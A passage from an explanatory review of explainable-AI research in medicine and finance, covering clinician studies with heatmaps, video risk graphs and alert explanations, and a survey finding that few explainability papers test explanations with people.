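Results were slightly better with heatmaps, by 1.5 points for the standard models and 2.2 for the biased ones. If the heatmaps had exposed the bias, they should have helped far more with the biased models, but they did not significantly reduce the harm from those models. Another University of Michigan version of the article describes a patient without pneumonia whom some clinicians diagnosed with it, even though the heatmap clearly marked areas outside the lungs.

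Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice such obvious signs and called the result surprising. A likely reason is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a model used but not how it used them, as Colin and colleagues suspected in their fox experiment. Every clinician knows that pneumonia affects the lungs, but to recognise the bias they also had to work out that the model was estimating the patient's age from the bones. A sentence stating that the prediction depended on age might have worked better. Clinicians may also examine a heatmap less closely in an online survey than when a real patient's treatment depends on it.

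Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% once they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The last gain was not significant, and it could have come from looking at the scans again, since the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence.

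### What clinicians ask for

Field studies can reveal needs that an experimenter would not think to test. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) followed a team in Norway for 18 months as it introduced a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. One researcher spent 73 hours with the clinicians, three of whom tried the system on nine infants.

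The developers had expected to need methods like SHAP or LIME. They first asked the clinicians what explanations they wanted, but the clinicians couldn't answer in the abstract. So the team showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. The clinicians were slightly worried about the second infant, but the model estimated the risk at 1%. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike".

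The team then watched three clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same signs. This led the developers to plot the model's prediction for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the moments it rated as risky. For the third infant, the graph rose near the end, where the clinicians found a clenched fist, which they judged harmless without other signs. For the eighth, the model estimated a risk of 76%, although the clinicians had seen little risk. They watched the video again and assessed the child further. They still found no clear signs, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

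Sporsem and colleagues conclude that clinicians trusted the system because they could check its predictions against their own judgement, without knowing how it worked inside. The graph is accurate in the narrow sense that it plots the model's own outputs, but it shows only when the estimated risk rose, not why. Nothing established that the model had reacted to the fist, so the clinicians may have gained both a useful prompt and a false idea of the model.

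The trial was also safer than ordinary use because the team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. Doctors usually can't diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence until a child is one or two. The study therefore documents how three people came to trust a system, but it doesn't show whether their decisions improved.

Clinicians who can examine the patient may not mind much when explanations conflict. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. The researchers showed them two explanations of the same alert. For one patient, the top factor in the first explanation was the vital sign that set off the hospital's alarm, but the second didn't list that sign.

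Most participants were not troubled by conflicting explanations as long as the alert was right. They would check the patient either way. By contrast, the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study were frustrated, and they often had only the model and its explanations to go on. However, every alert in the interviews was correct, so we can't infer how clinicians would handle conflicting explanations of a false alarm. We also can't determine which explanation was accurate by comparing them with the alarm, because a model that predicts hours ahead may rely on other signs.

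People don't always use explanations they understand. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (2026) describes a test of software for adjusting ventilators in which nurses and physicians correctly read a chart of feature importance. But the nurses said that nursing staff would probably not use the chart, and participants wondered what they were supposed to do with the information.

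Carvalho and colleagues' third goal, reading time, seems to have been less of an obstacle in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). Clinicians estimating the age of a pregnancy from scans took 17.2 seconds per image with the model's predictions alone and 19.6 seconds with explanations as well, a difference that was not significant. But times varied so much that the study could have missed a real delay of several seconds. The clinicians' average rating of their comfort with using such models in practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after it.

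Some financial institutions use language models to turn SHAP values into prose, aiming to make explanations easier for call-centre staff and compliance officers to read. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that the prose may be plausible but inaccurate. Even if the SHAP values are right, the language model can introduce errors, and staff who see only the prose have no way to catch them. A bank could reduce this risk by showing the original values next to the text.

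### How often researchers test explanations on people

Developers could discover many of these problems by testing their explanations on the people they are meant for. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, estimated how often this happens. They searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, found in a large database, for terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and read the 253 papers this left. They found that 128 papers, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested explanations with people.

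The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study" or "participants" and could miss papers that describe their tests in those words. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users. The two surveys cover different kinds of papers, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that most researchers don't test their explanations on people.

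Some papers that mentioned human evaluation but did not carry one out treated an explanation as obviously understandable because it was short or in everyday language. Carvalho and colleagues make a similar unsupported assumption when they infer understandability from accuracy.

Medical research has the same gap. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviews 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in local clinics. Fifteen did not mention explanations, three used them only during development, and two showed them to clinical users. None of the 20 checked whether users understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

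A test with people doesn't necessarily measure understanding. Suh and colleagues counted any evaluation with human participants, and many of the 128 papers they counted only asked people whether an explanation seemed explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. The share of papers that test whether more accurate explanations help people understand a model must be even smaller.
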